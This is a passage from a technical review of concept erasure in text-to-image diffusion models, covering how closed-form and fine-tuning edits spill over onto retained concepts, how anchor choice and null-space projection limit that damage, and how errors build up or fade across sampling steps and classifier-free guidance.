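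Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate this spillover for real concepts in *SPEED* and call its squared length the prior shift. Their method, also called SPEED, edits cross-attention in closed form, much as UCE does. The predicted trend also appears in finished images. When Lee and colleagues erased artistic styles, the closer a retained style's text vector was to that of an erased style, the less often models drew the retained style correctly. This matches the link between similarity and damage in the SEE benchmark.

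The empty prompt's vectors affect every image through guidance. The vector of CLIP's start token also affects every image. CLIP puts this token before each prompt and processes the text from left to right, so the token's vector is always the same. Li and colleagues constrain the edit to leave the outputs for both unchanged. When they added this constraint to a simpler version of their method and erased Van Gogh's style, FID on COCO captions, measured against the original model's images, improved from 26.3 to 25.0.

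Protecting the empty prompt helps fine-tuning methods as well. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) tested seven existing methods with and without a retain term that covered only the empty prompt. Accuracy on retained objects rose for six of them. Concept ablation rose from 76% to 83%, compared with 90.5% for the unedited model, and also erased more thoroughly. ESD gained only two points and erased less, so weaker erasure may explain its gain.

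### Null-space projection

An edit can avoid spillover on a chosen set of prompts if it acts only on directions that their text vectors don't use. *Forgetting Outside the Box* applied a similar idea to the gradients of neural networks in 2020. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, use it for concept erasure. (This is not the group behind the EMMA benchmark.)

HOSE collects the text vectors of the prompts to protect as the columns of a matrix $C_P$. When erasing nudity and violence, the researchers drew these prompts at random from COCO captions. HOSE then computes the eigenvectors of $C_P C_P^T$, which are perpendicular directions in the space of text vectors. Each eigenvalue measures how heavily the protected prompts use that direction. HOSE keeps the directions that they hardly use, those with eigenvalues below a threshold, and builds a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from a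 vector.

The edit is then $\Delta P$ instead of $\Delta$. Because $PC_P$ is close to zero, $(\Delta P)C_P$ is too, so the protected prompts keep nearly the same keys and values. Directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero form the null space, which gives the technique its name.

Within the permitted directions, HOSE makes the edited matrix give the same output for the target and its replacement. If $d$ is the difference between their text vectors, this requires $(W+\Delta P)d = 0$, and the solution is

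$$\Delta = -W d\,(Pd)^{\dagger}$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a version of the inverse that also works for vectors and non-square matrices. One calculation per key or value matrix replaces training.

HOSE varies the threshold with depth. It permits fewer directions in the first cross-attention layers, where errors pass through more of the U-Net, and more in most of the deeper ones. A noise-injection test supports the stricter limit in the first layers.

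### The cost of protecting prompts

The projection makes the edit larger. In the earlier example, the edit can now use only $Pc_1$, the part of the target vector that lies in permitted directions. The smallest edit that still changes the target's value by $r$ is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(Pc_1)^T}{\lVert Pc_1\rVert^2}$$

and its size is $\lVert r\rVert / \lVert Pc_1\rVert$. If only 0.2 of the target vector's length lies in the permitted directions, the edit must be five times larger than without the projection. Protected prompts don't notice, but an unprotected prompt whose cosine with $Pc_1$ is just 0.1 now changes by half of $r$. In HOSE the same arithmetic applies to the difference vector $d$.

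Protecting more prompts leaves fewer directions for the edit. CLIP's text vectors have only 768 independent directions, and every protected vector that isn't a combination of the others uses one up. Methods therefore treat directions with small but non-zero eigenvalues as free, which slightly disturbs the protected prompts. Li and colleagues describe a dilemma between protecting too few concepts and leaving too few directions for the edit, so they protect only concepts with an above-average prior shift. In the Van Gogh test, this filter cut the average FID for four other artists from 48 to 38.

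Wei and colleagues tested different thresholds for HOSE. They counted exposed body parts in images from prompts that tend to produce nudity, and compared images for COCO captions with the original model's.

| Permitted directions | Exposed body parts | CLIP score on COCO | LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no edit | 560 | 26.38 | – |
| Few in every layer | 178 | 26.20 | 0.35 |
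| HOSE's mixture | 116 | 26.12 | 0.40 |
| Many in every layer | 54 | 25.25 | 0.46 |

When the edit was less constrained, it erased concepts more thoroughly but also changed ordinary images more. The test captions came from the same dataset as the protected ones, so this test could easily miss damage to other kinds of prompts.

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of that damage. Wu, Lu and colleagues used SPEED to erase 100 celebrities one after another. The CLIP score fell from 31.7 to 30.3 for the celebrities they meant to retain, and from 26.5 to 22.1 for unrelated COCO captions. The number of celebrities erased does not by itself explain the COCO drop, since the score was still 26.2 when Li and colleagues erased 100 in a single edit.

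Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how separate edits add up. Suppose each of 100 edits changes an unprotected prompt's value by 1% of $r$. The changes total 100% of $r$ if they all point the same way, but only 10% if they are mutually perpendicular. Using the same replacement each time, such as "a person", increases interference because every edit can then respond to the part of a prompt that resembles "a person". Their method keeps the replacement's value fixed and, when it detects interference, makes the new edit perpendicular to the main directions of earlier ones. After 100 erasures, its COCO score was 26.2.

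### Does the damage stay local?

In the cosine example, damage should be heavy near the target and light elsewhere. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* by measuring how each erasure affected many other concepts. They chose 25 concepts from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. After each erasure, they generated 500 images of every concept and counted how often the right label was among a classifier's top five guesses.

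In the graph of the results, each link shows how much erasing one concept damages another. Erasing "English springer" with the empty prompt as the anchor removed the springer and clearly damaged the four other dog breeds. Most concepts outside the dog group barely changed. The pattern was the same for other targets and in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote", a small structure that holds church bells. Both got worse after every erasure, including those of Taylor Swift and nudity. The original model drew them correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. These concepts may start close to failure, so a shift too small to spoil images of a fire engine is enough to spoil images of an oboe. The linear formula predicts changes in the denoiser's output, and the same change can lower accuracy far more for one concept than for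 another.

The graph is also asymmetric, so erasing A can harm B more than erasing B harms A. The cosine example allows for this even though the cosine between A and B is the same in both directions, because the spillover is $r\cos\varphi$ and $r$ depends on which concept is the target.

Top-five accuracy probably makes the damage look more local than it is, because a distorted fire engine can still count as correct if the classifier ranks "fire engine" fifth. In one of the HOSE tests, erasing a concept also affected unrelated ones. After Wei and colleagues erased "tench", a fish, detection of churches and cassette players fell by 11 percentage points each. They suspect that the concepts share textures or backgrounds. Chance could also explain the drops. Nearly all the figures in this test are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that there were 36 images per class, so each drop would be only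 four images.

### The choice of anchor

The anchor determines $r$. If the edit gives the target the anchor's value, then $r = W(c_* - c_1)$, where $c_*$ is the anchor's text vector. With unit-length vectors, an anchor with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target is at a distance of 0.63 from it, while one with a similarity of 0.1 is at a distance of 1.34. If $W$ stretches all directions about equally, the closer anchor causes less than half as much spillover on every other prompt as the farther one.

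Bui and colleagues tested seven anchors for one target in each group. Synonyms caused the least damage but left the target largely intact. Unrelated anchors caused about as much damage as the empty prompt. General terms such as "dog" still harmed related concepts. Close relatives that weren't synonyms worked best, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck". Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models keep their abilities better when the outputs for the target and the anchor start out closer.

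Bui and colleagues used their finding to design Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), a method that searches for an anchor during training. The search avoids synonyms by favouring concepts whose output is far from the edited model's output for the target, and finds close relatives by favouring concepts that the edit disturbs most. The loss also penalises changes to the model's original output for the anchor. After AGE erased five object classes at once, a classifier's top prediction was correct for 74% of images of five retained classes, compared with 78% for the original model, 41% for ESD and 23% for UCE. Since AGE changes both the anchor and the retain term, the better anchor may account for only part of this gain.

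### Distance between the denoiser's outputs

Text vectors are only a rough guide to how the denoiser treats two prompts. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, measure similarity from the denoiser's outputs instead. They give it the same $K$ noisy latents with each prompt and average the squared difference:

$$d(p_a,p_b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert e(z_k,t_k,p_a) - e(z_k,t_k,p_b)\rVert^2$$

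They call this the score-prediction distance. The distance between a target and its anchor is essentially the training loss before the first update, so it directly measures how much the output has to change.

To erase "apple", their method, LACU, first uses a language model to generate rewrites of each apple prompt that keep the scene. For example, "a sliced apple on a wooden cutting board" might become "a sliced red fruit on a wooden cutting board". LACU trains the diffusion model towards the rewrite with the smallest distance. It also uses this distance to find the ten retained concepts closest to the target, and trains the model to keep its previous outputs for them. The loss includes a penalty on the size of the weight change.

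George and colleagues compared LACU with 12 other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a vision-language model to check the images. After one erasure, every method except UCE scored lower on related concepts than on general prompts. ESD-x scored 55% on related concepts and 77% on general prompts, LACU scored 84% and 89%, and UCE scored 65% and 39%. The unedited model scored 89%, so erasure often worsened results on unrelated prompts too.

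AGE scored 49% on related concepts, while concept ablation, which doesn't adapt its anchor, scored 73%. George and colleagues attribute this to AGE not protecting neighbours. The cosine example suggests a similar explanation, because a closer anchor makes $r$ smaller but doesn't change the cosine between the target and its neighbours.

LACU's distance measure helped mainly over repeated erasures. After ten erasures, related concepts scored 74% when LACU used this measure to choose anchors and neighbours, 61% when it used CLIP similarity, and 41% with fixed anchors. After one erasure, the scores were 84%, 81% and 88%, though the fixed-anchor version removed the target less often. All these comparisons change the anchors and the protected neighbours together, so they can't separate the two effects.

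Another experiment fits the linear account more directly. With its penalty on weight changes but no protection for related concepts, LACU scored 78% on general prompts after ten erasures but 39% on related ones. In the linear account, shrinking the edit reduces its effect on all other prompts by the same factor, so related prompts are still affected most.

A small distance between outputs doesn't guarantee a large overlap between the derivatives $J$. Two prompts could produce similar noise estimates using different weights, and an edit for one would then barely affect the other. The distance is a good measure of how far the target's output must move, but it predicts less reliably which neighbours will move with it.

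### Where the linear picture fails

The cosine example is exact for a single matrix but not for a real U-Net, for several reasons. One is the softmax in cross-attention, which turns the match scores between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two text vectors match a position equally well, so each gets a weight of 50%. If an edit to $W_K$ raises one match score by 1, its weight becomes 73%, close to the 75% that the linear formula predicts. If the edit raises the score by 5, the weight becomes 99%, while the linear formula gives an impossible 175%. Edits to $W_V$ avoid this problem within their own layer, but they change the image features that later layers compute their queries from.

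Edits in successive layers also multiply. For two matrices in a row,

$$(W_2+\Delta_2)(W_1+\Delta_1) = W_2W_1 + W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2W_1 + \Delta_2\Delta_1$$

and the linear formula leaves out the last term. If each edit is 1% as large as the original matrix, this term is around 0.01% of the original product, but with edits of 30% it can reach 9%.

In real prompts, a concept's vector also varies with the wording, because CLIP's text encoder mixes earlier words into the vectors of later ones. For example, "dog" has a different vector in "a muddy dog" than in "a wooden dog". An edit based on the concept's name alone can therefore miss some of the target's vectors and unexpectedly affect some of a retained concept's vectors.

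Fine-tuning also changes $J$, because each update slightly alters how the output depends on the weights, and ESD makes 1,000 updates. *UNO* found that the cosine between forget and retain gradients fell during unlearning, so an overlap measured at the start can be wrong by the end. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) notes that linear predictions generally differ from the behaviour of trained networks of practical size.

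*TRACE* (2025) avoids the linear formula by assuming that the output changes by at most a constant $L$ times the weight change. A small edit then has at most a proportionally small effect on unrelated prompts. But $L$ may be very large in a deep network, and the limit doesn't distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. After "horse" is erased, it is the same for "donkey" as for "teapot".

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* relies on a weaker condition than linearity, namely that the ranking of inputs by how much an update affects them stays fairly stable during training. Where this holds, the overlap at the start of training can still identify the concepts most at risk, even if it gives a wrong estimate of the damage.

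## Theory of the whole sampling run: when a small change grows

Editing the weights changes the denoiser's output at every step, and each changed output alters the latent that enters the next step. A 50-step run may therefore end far from the original image even if no single output changed much. The run may also end close to the original image, because later steps can shrink a deviation as well as enlarge it.

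### A recursion for the deviation

With its terms collected, the DDIM update is

$$z_{t-1} = A_t\,z_t + B_t\,e(z_t,t),\qquad A_t=\sqrt{\frac{a_{t-1}}{a_t}},\qquad B_t=\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}-\sqrt{\frac{a_{t-1}(1-a_t)}{a_t}}$$

Here $t-1$ stands for the next noise level that the sampler visits. Suppose we run the original and the edited model from the same seed. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between their latents, and let $\eta_t$ be the change that the edit makes in the noise estimate for one and the same latent. The old gap passes through the update, and the edit adds a new error. If the gap is small, it changes the noise estimate by about $G_t\delta_t$, where $G_t$ is the derivative of the estimate with respect to the latent (the earlier $J$ was the derivative with respect to the weights). This gives

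$$\delta_{t-1} \approx (A_t + B_t G_t)\,\delta_t + B_t\,\eta_t$$

*Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* (Zhong, Yan and Zhang, 2025) derives this recursion for models compressed to run faster. *Error Propagation Mechanisms and Compensation Strategies for Quantized Diffusion* (2025) uses the same kind of recursion for models with low-precision weights. The algebra doesn't depend on where the error comes from, so it also holds for error introduced by an edit.

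The term in brackets is the amplification factor. Both models start from the same noise, so the initial gap is zero. The final gap is the sum of the new errors from all steps, each multiplied by the amplification factors of all later steps.

Suppose the amplification factor is a single number $\rho$ and every step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction. After 50 steps the total error is $0.01\,(1-\rho^{50})/(1-\rho)$, or 0.50 when $\rho$ is 1.

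| Amplification factor | What remains of the first step's error | Total after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0008 | 0.18 |
| 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.1092 | 2.09 |

The total is therefore small at a factor of 0.95 and large at 1.05. The factor also determines which steps matter most. At 0.95, the last 12 steps contribute half of the total, while at 1.05 the first 12 or 13 do.

The example adds all the errors in one direction. If they were mutually perpendicular, the total at a factor of 1.00 would be only 0.07. The errors from an actual edit are probably closer to the first case, because the same weight change acts at every step and neighbouring steps have similar latents. But the edit could push a latent that is still mostly noise in quite a different direction from one that is nearly finished.

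### Which deviations grow

In a real model, the amplification factor is a matrix that can stretch the gap in some directions and shrink it in others. Zhong and colleagues measured its spectral norm, the largest stretch in any direction, for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The norm, averaged over 100 generated images, was above 1 across the timesteps, so they concluded that errors tend to accumulate exponentially.

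The measurement doesn't establish exponential growth. If one step doubles a gap's width and halves its height, and the next step does the reverse, each step has a norm of 2, but together they leave the gap unchanged. The gap grows exponentially only if it keeps pointing in directions that the following steps stretch.

Some stretching is also necessary for a model to work. Suppose that real images follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction. An exact deterministic sampler turns noise with standard deviation 1 into values with standard deviation $\sigma$, so it multiplies the gap between any two starting points by $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 3$, the gap triples over the run, which is an average factor of 1.02 in each of 50 steps. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it shrinks to a tenth of its size, an average factor of 0.955 per step.

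A gap that appears partway through undergoes only the rest of the stretching. From noise level $t$ to the end, the multiplier is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{a_t\sigma^2 + 1 - a_t}}$$

For $\sigma = 3$, this factor is almost 3 at the start, 1.34 when $a_t$ is 0.5, and 1.05 when $a_t$ is 0.9. An early error therefore changes the final image most when it lies along a direction in which images vary widely, while the sampler largely removes an early error along a direction in which they hardly vary. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) reached the same conclusion from the exact solution for Gaussian data.

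Although images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the Gaussian approximation reproduces how real models respond to perturbations during sampling. It also found that trained denoisers behave almost linearly at high noise levels. The approximation is therefore most reliable in the early steps, where errors have the most sampling steps left to pass through.

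### What guidance does to an edit

Classifier-free guidance combines two noise estimates, so an edit can enter each step twice. Let $\Delta_c$ be the change in the estimate with the prompt and $\Delta_u$ the change in the estimate with the empty prompt, both for the same latent. The guided estimate then changes by

$$\eta = w\,\Delta_c - (w-1)\,\Delta_u$$

Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, use this formula for the errors of a trained model. At $w = 7.5$ it gives these results:

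| Change with the prompt | Change with the empty prompt | Change in the guided estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 0.075 |
| none | 0.01 | 0.065 |
| 0.01 | 0.01, same direction | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.01, perpendicular | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 0.01, opposite direction | 0.140 |

In the 50-step example with an amplification factor of 1.00, a change of 0.01 in the prompted estimate alone would bring the total to 3.75 instead of 0.50. Guidance also changes the amplification factor, because $G_t$ becomes $7.5$ times the derivative of the prompted estimate minus $6.5$ times that of the empty-prompt estimate.

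Ho and Salimans use one network for both estimates, so a weight edit will usually change both. How similar the two changes are should depend on the edited layers. ESD-x modifies the layers that take in the prompt, so its effect may vary more between prompts than ESD-u's. If so, guidance would amplify more of ESD-x's effect. But Lu and colleagues found almost the same accuracy on other concepts for both versions, so this difference doesn't show in finished images. The two versions may also change the estimates by different amounts, which would hide any effect of guidance.

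Another kind of fine-tuning provides direct evidence that the empty-prompt estimate matters. In *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned to accept new inputs, such as a reference picture or a camera position. These models had become poor at generating images without any input. The researchers kept the fine-tuned model's estimate for the input but took the empty-input estimate from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. For Versatile Diffusion, which makes variations of a picture, this improved FID from 8.38 to 6.68 without further training. Taking the empty-input estimate from PixArt-α, which has a different architecture, improved FID further, to 6.29.

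The same repair could backfire on an erased model. It sets $\Delta_u$ to zero, which helps if the edit shifted the empty-prompt estimate most. But if the edit shifted both estimates equally, the repair would stop the shifts from cancelling and leave an error 7.5 times as large as either one. Developers would also have to distribute the unedited model along with the erased one, which defeats the purpose of erasure.

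A worse empty-prompt estimate can even be useful. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) describes Karras and colleagues' explanation that guidance improves images because the weaker estimate contains the same systematic errors as the stronger one, only larger, so the subtraction cancels them. With $w = 7.5$, errors of 0.0100 with the prompt and 0.0115 without it nearly cancel, leaving $0.0750 - 0.0748 = 0.0002$. The effect of damage to the empty-prompt estimate therefore depends as much on its direction relative to the error in the prompted estimate as on its size.

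### Does a chain of steps always accumulate errors?

*On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (Li and van der Schaar, 2023) points out that errors don't necessarily build up just because each step feeds the next. If every step removed all the error in its input, the final image would contain only the error of the last step. The paper cites conditional random fields, an older type of sequence model, as a chain in which errors don't build up.

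Their theory uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are the same. The modular error $E_t^{\text{mod}}$ measures how far one denoising step is from the ideal step, given the latents it receives. The cumulative error $E_t^{\text{cumu}}$ compares the distribution of the model's latents after that step with that of real images carrying the same amount of noise. The two are related by

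$$E_t^{\text{cumu}} = \mu_t\,E_{t+1}^{\text{cumu}} + E_t^{\text{mod}}$$

where $t+1$ is the previous step in generation and $\mu_t$ is their amplification factor. Whether errors accumulate depends on $\mu_t$. Li and van der Schaar prove that

$$E_t^{\text{cumu}} \ge E_{t+1}^{\text{cumu}} + E_t^{\text{mod}}$$

which means that $\mu_t$ is at least 1 and no step removes earlier error. The proof needs two assumptions. One is that the denoiser's output follows a standard Gaussian distribution whatever the distribution of its inputs. The other is that the entropy of the latents, a measure of their spread, never increases as generation proceeds.

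The first assumption is strong. Training pushes the output towards Gaussian noise for properly noised images, but an edited model may reach unusual latents, and there is little reason to expect the output to be exactly Gaussian noise for those.

A general property of KL divergence also gives the opposite inequality. Consider the pair formed by the latent before a step and the latent after it. The divergence between the model's pairs and the ideal pairs is exactly $E_{t+1}^{\text{cumu}} + E_t^{\text{mod}}$. Dropping the earlier latent discards information, which can't increase the divergence, so

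$$E_t^{\text{cumu}} \le E_{t+1}^{\text{cumu}} + E_t^{\text{mod}}$$

This holds without either assumption. If both assumptions also hold, so do both inequalities, and errors measured this way add exactly rather than multiply. This is compatible with a factor of 1.05 in the earlier recursion because that recursion concerns distances between individual latents. Doubling every number in both sets of latents would double those distances but leave the KL divergence unchanged.

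The cumulative error is closely related to exposure bias, the mismatch between the latents a denoiser is trained on and those it receives during sampling. In ordinary training the latents are noised real images, but during sampling they are computed from the denoiser's own earlier predictions and carry their errors. ESD reduces this mismatch only for the target concept, because it trains on latents the edited model generates from that concept's prompt. If the edit shifts a retained prompt's latents away from those used in training, the loss does not correct the denoiser's errors on them.

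To test their theory, Li and van der Schaar trained models on small versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures and compared 1,000 generated latents with 1,000 noised real images at each step. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples, because they couldn't calculate the KL divergence directly. The distance grew rapidly towards the end of generation. Some of that rise is probably unavoidable, since heavy noise in the early steps hides differences that become visible as the noise disappears.

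Adding a penalty on this distance to the training loss made the curve nearly flat. FID improved from 3.61 to 2.93 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.62 to 2.55 on ImageNet. This improvement is better evidence than the original curve that the mismatch lowers image quality, although the penalty could also have helped in other ways.

### The path-based bound

Theorists usually limit the total effect of denoising errors by comparing entire trajectories instead of finished images. Their results use the score, which is the noise estimate divided by $-\sqrt{1-a_t}$. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, give the standard bound as

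$$\text{TV}(p,\hat p) \;\lesssim\; e^{-T}\sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\mathcal N)} \;+\; \frac{\text{poly}(d,T)}{N} \;+\; \varepsilon\sqrt{T}$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it compares the distribution of real images, $p$, with the distribution of the model's images, $\hat p$. The first term covers the error from starting with pure Gaussian noise $\mathcal N$. The second covers the error from taking $N$ separate steps, and $d$ is the number of values in an image. The third covers the score error, whose average square is at most $\varepsilon^2$ at every noise level. The sign $\lesssim$ means that constant factors are left out.

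$T$ is the diffusion horizon, the length of time the noising process runs. In the standard process, the image's contribution shrinks by a factor of $e^{-T}$, so less than 2% of it remains at $T = 4$. The horizon is separate from the number of sampler steps, $N$. In *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026), each step has length $T/N$. Going from 25 steps to 50 therefore halves the step length, which reduces the second term of the bound but leaves $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ unchanged.

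The square root comes from Girsanov's theorem, which *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) states with its constants. If two random processes start alike and receive the same kind of fresh noise but drift differently, the KL divergence between their complete trajectories is a quarter of the average squared difference in drift, added up over time. Here the drift contains twice the score, so a score error of $\varepsilon$ gives a divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2T$. Pinsker's inequality, which limits TV to the square root of half the KL divergence, then gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{T/2}$. The finished image is part of the trajectory, so its distribution can't differ by more than that of the whole trajectory.

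With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 4$, the score error can change the probability of any event by at most 1.4 percentage points. At $T = 16$, the limit is 2.8 points. Adding or multiplying errors over 50 steps would suggest much larger changes.

For realistic edits, though, the bound can easily be useless. The error $\varepsilon$ is the length of a vector with one entry for each number in the latent, and Stable Diffusion's latent has four numbers at each of its 4,096 positions. An error of 0.01 in every entry makes $\varepsilon$ 1.28 and the bound 1.8 at $T = 4$, but total variation distance can never exceed 1. The same change in the noise estimate also changes the score more in late steps. When $\sqrt{1-a_t}$ is 0.1, a change of 0.01 in the noise estimate changes the score by 0.1.

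A small average error also doesn't rule out rare failures. In *Score Accuracy Along the Forward Diffusion Does Not Certify Numerical Stability*, Zhou (2026) constructs denoisers that have an arbitrarily small average error but still produce wildly wrong values in rare runs. The large errors lie in regions that properly noised images almost never reach, so they add almost nothing to the average. If the sampler's discrete steps carry a latent into one of these regions, each later step pushes it further out. In tests with a small network, Zhou saw large growth along rare trajectories while the overall error stayed small. Restricting the predicted clean image to the range of real data suppressed the growth.

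### Score errors that leave the distribution unchanged

The path-based bound can also greatly overstate the damage. Some score errors move latents around without changing how many there are in any region, just as water can circle in a basin without changing its level anywhere. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) splits the score error into this circulating part and a gradient part, and proves that only the gradient part affects the distribution of images.

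In one of their examples, two score estimates have the same total error, but the one with only circulating errors generates the right distribution, while the one with gradient errors misses whole clusters of data. They also trained three sizes of model on small pictures of clothing. The rank correlation between FID and the gradient part of the error was 0.96 or 0.97, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 for the total error. The advantage was largest for the smallest model.

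In an extreme case of alteration without a side effect, an edit that added a purely circulating error could change the picture for every seed and still leave the collection of pictures as good and as varied as before.

Guidance can turn such harmless errors into harmful ones. A field of arrows that circulates without changing one distribution generally changes another, and the guided distribution differs from both the prompted and the unprompted one. Luo and colleagues call this effect error activation. They prove that, for a class of mixtures of Gaussian clusters, it eventually becomes the larger source of error as guidance gets stronger. Their image evidence consists of visual comparisons on CIFAR-10, where filtering out the circulating part helped objects keep their structure under strong guidance.

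### Early errors and clusters of images

Giapitzakis and colleagues object to the path-based approach for a different reason: trajectories that separate early may come together again, so later steps can attenuate early errors. Instead of one limit for every possible event, they calculate a limit for each property $f$ of the images, such as brightness or whether a dog is present. Apart from the error in the starting noise, the average of $f$ changes by at most about

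$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\log(1+C)} + \varepsilon^2T$$

The horizon $T$ now appears only in the second term, which is tiny when $\varepsilon$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 16$, that term is 0.0016.

The constant $C$ measures how far probability has to move to change the average of $f$. If all images form one connected cluster, a small shift is enough, and $C$ is modest for every property. For a standard Gaussian distribution, $C$ is at most 1, so the first term is about $1.3\,\varepsilon$ however long the horizon is. This is because an early latent in such a distribution determines little about the finished image, so an early error has little effect on it.

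If images form several separate clusters, $C$ is still small for a property with the same average in every cluster, because that average can change through movement within clusters. But $C$ can be huge for the share of images in each cluster, which changes only if probability crosses the gaps between clusters. In that case, the new bound may be no better than the old one.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. For the prompt "a pet", cats and dogs are equally common, with cats centered at −5 and dogs at +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. An exact deterministic sampler preserves the order of the starting values, so negative noise becomes a cat and positive noise becomes a dog. An edit then pushes every latent up by 0.1 at the start of sampling.

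| Start | Image without the push | Image with the push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.48, a dog | 5.61, a dog | 0.13 |
| −0.05 | −3.25, a cat | 3.25, a dog | 6.50 |

Most images barely change, but about 4% turn from cats into dogs, and the share of dogs rises from 50% to 54%. If cats and dogs were equally bright on average, the average brightness of all the images would stay the same. A push of 0.1 at the very end of sampling would move each image by 0.1 and turn almost none of the cats into dogs.

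Guidance acts in the same period. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) analyses a model with two clusters and finds that guidance has almost no effect once a trajectory is firmly headed for one cluster, because the prompted and unprompted estimates then agree. This result assumes exact estimates. If an edit changes the two estimates differently, they no longer agree, and guidance multiplies the discrepancy in late steps too. The early steps are still the riskiest for anything that depends on which cluster the trajectory reaches. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) likewise attributes the structural collapse of images after erasure to interference with early steps.

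Giapitzakis and colleagues connect their theorem with earlier findings that diffusion models can make convincing images while getting the proportions of different classes wrong. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia measured a shift towards men in images for neutral prompts after ESD. This shift fits the same pattern, but it could equally come from a large direct change in the noise estimates. Benchmarks that only check whether each picture shows a pet would miss a change from 50% dogs to 54%.

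### From a trained model to an edited one

The theorems compare a trained model with the true distribution of images, whereas studying erasure requires comparing an edited model with its original. Applying the theorems to erasure is therefore an inference, and it works better for some results than for others.

The recursion needs no change, because it doesn't involve the true distribution. Girsanov's theorem also still applies, since it holds for any two processes with the same start and the same fresh noise. *Score as Action* (2025) uses it to limit the divergence between a fine-tuned diffusion model and the pretrained one. $\varepsilon$ then becomes the average gap between the two models' scores. But the bound doesn't cover DDIM, which many people use, because DDIM adds no fresh noise after the start.

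The attenuation result transfers less easily. Giapitzakis and colleagues' first lemma applies to any two such processes, but their improved bound relies on the original process being the exact reverse of adding noise. An original model such as Stable Diffusion only approximates that reverse. Guidance worsens the approximation because, as *Guidance as Variance Matching* notes, the guided score isn't the score of any noised distribution. It is therefore plausible, but not proved, that later steps attenuate the early effects of an edit.

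One can avoid this problem by comparing both models with the true distribution. If both are close to it for a retained prompt, they must be close to each other. This helps little with prompts that the original model already handles badly, such as many prompts with two objects.

George and colleagues apply a similar picture to erasure, treating the noise estimates as a field that steers latents towards images. They argue that redirecting a concept to a distant anchor distorts the field so much that it can deflect neighbouring trajectories. They offer this as an intuition for their method, and it does not determine how far a deflected trajectory ends from its original endpoint. For a given retained prompt, one could measure the initial distortion by running the edited and original models on the same latents and comparing their guided estimates at each step.

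## Experiments that vary the size of the weight change

Fine-tuning may cause side effects simply because it moves the weights too far from their original values. If so, large weight changes should harm a model even when they are unrelated to erasure. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by rounding a model's weights, adding noise to chosen layers, and erasing many concepts in a row.

### Rounding the whole U-Net

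Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and faster. The simplest form rounds every weight to the nearest permitted value, of which there are 256 with 8 bits and 16 with 4 bits. Quantization changes weights throughout the U-Net and isn't aimed at any concept.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), who are not the group behind SPEED, measured in *Q-Diffusion* how rounding errors develop during sampling. They ran a small CIFAR-10 model for 100 DDIM steps on a batch of 64 images and calculated the mean squared difference between the original and rounded models' outputs at each step. The difference was far larger with 4 bits than with 5 or 8, and it grew quickly over the run. This is consistent with errors accumulating, but the later differences combine new rounding errors with the effects of earlier ones, so the amplification factor can't be calculated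 from them.

They also measured FID for models with rounded weights on three sets of images:

| Images | Original | 8 bits, nearest value | 4 bits, nearest value | 4 bits, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.22 | 4.71 | 141.47 | 5.09 |
| Bedrooms | 2.98 | 3.02 | 82.69 | 4.86 |
| Churches | 4.06 | 3.84 | 32.54 | 4.45 |

With 4 bits, the gaps between permitted values are 17 times as wide as with 8 bits, so a typical rounding error is about 17 times as large. The 8-bit errors hardly affected FID and the 4-bit errors did severe damage, as the distance explanation predicts.

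The last column is harder to explain by how far the weights moved. For calibrated rounding, Li and colleagues collected inputs from throughout the sampling run and adjusted the rounding so that each block's output stayed close to the original. This can mean rounding a weight to a permitted value other than the nearest one. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs of 1 by weights of 0.4 and adds the results, so the correct output is 0.8, and the only permitted weights are 0 and 1. Rounding both weights to the nearest value gives an output of 0. Rounding one up and the other down gives 1, which is much closer to 0.8, even though it moves the weights farther, by a distance of 0.72 instead of 0.57.

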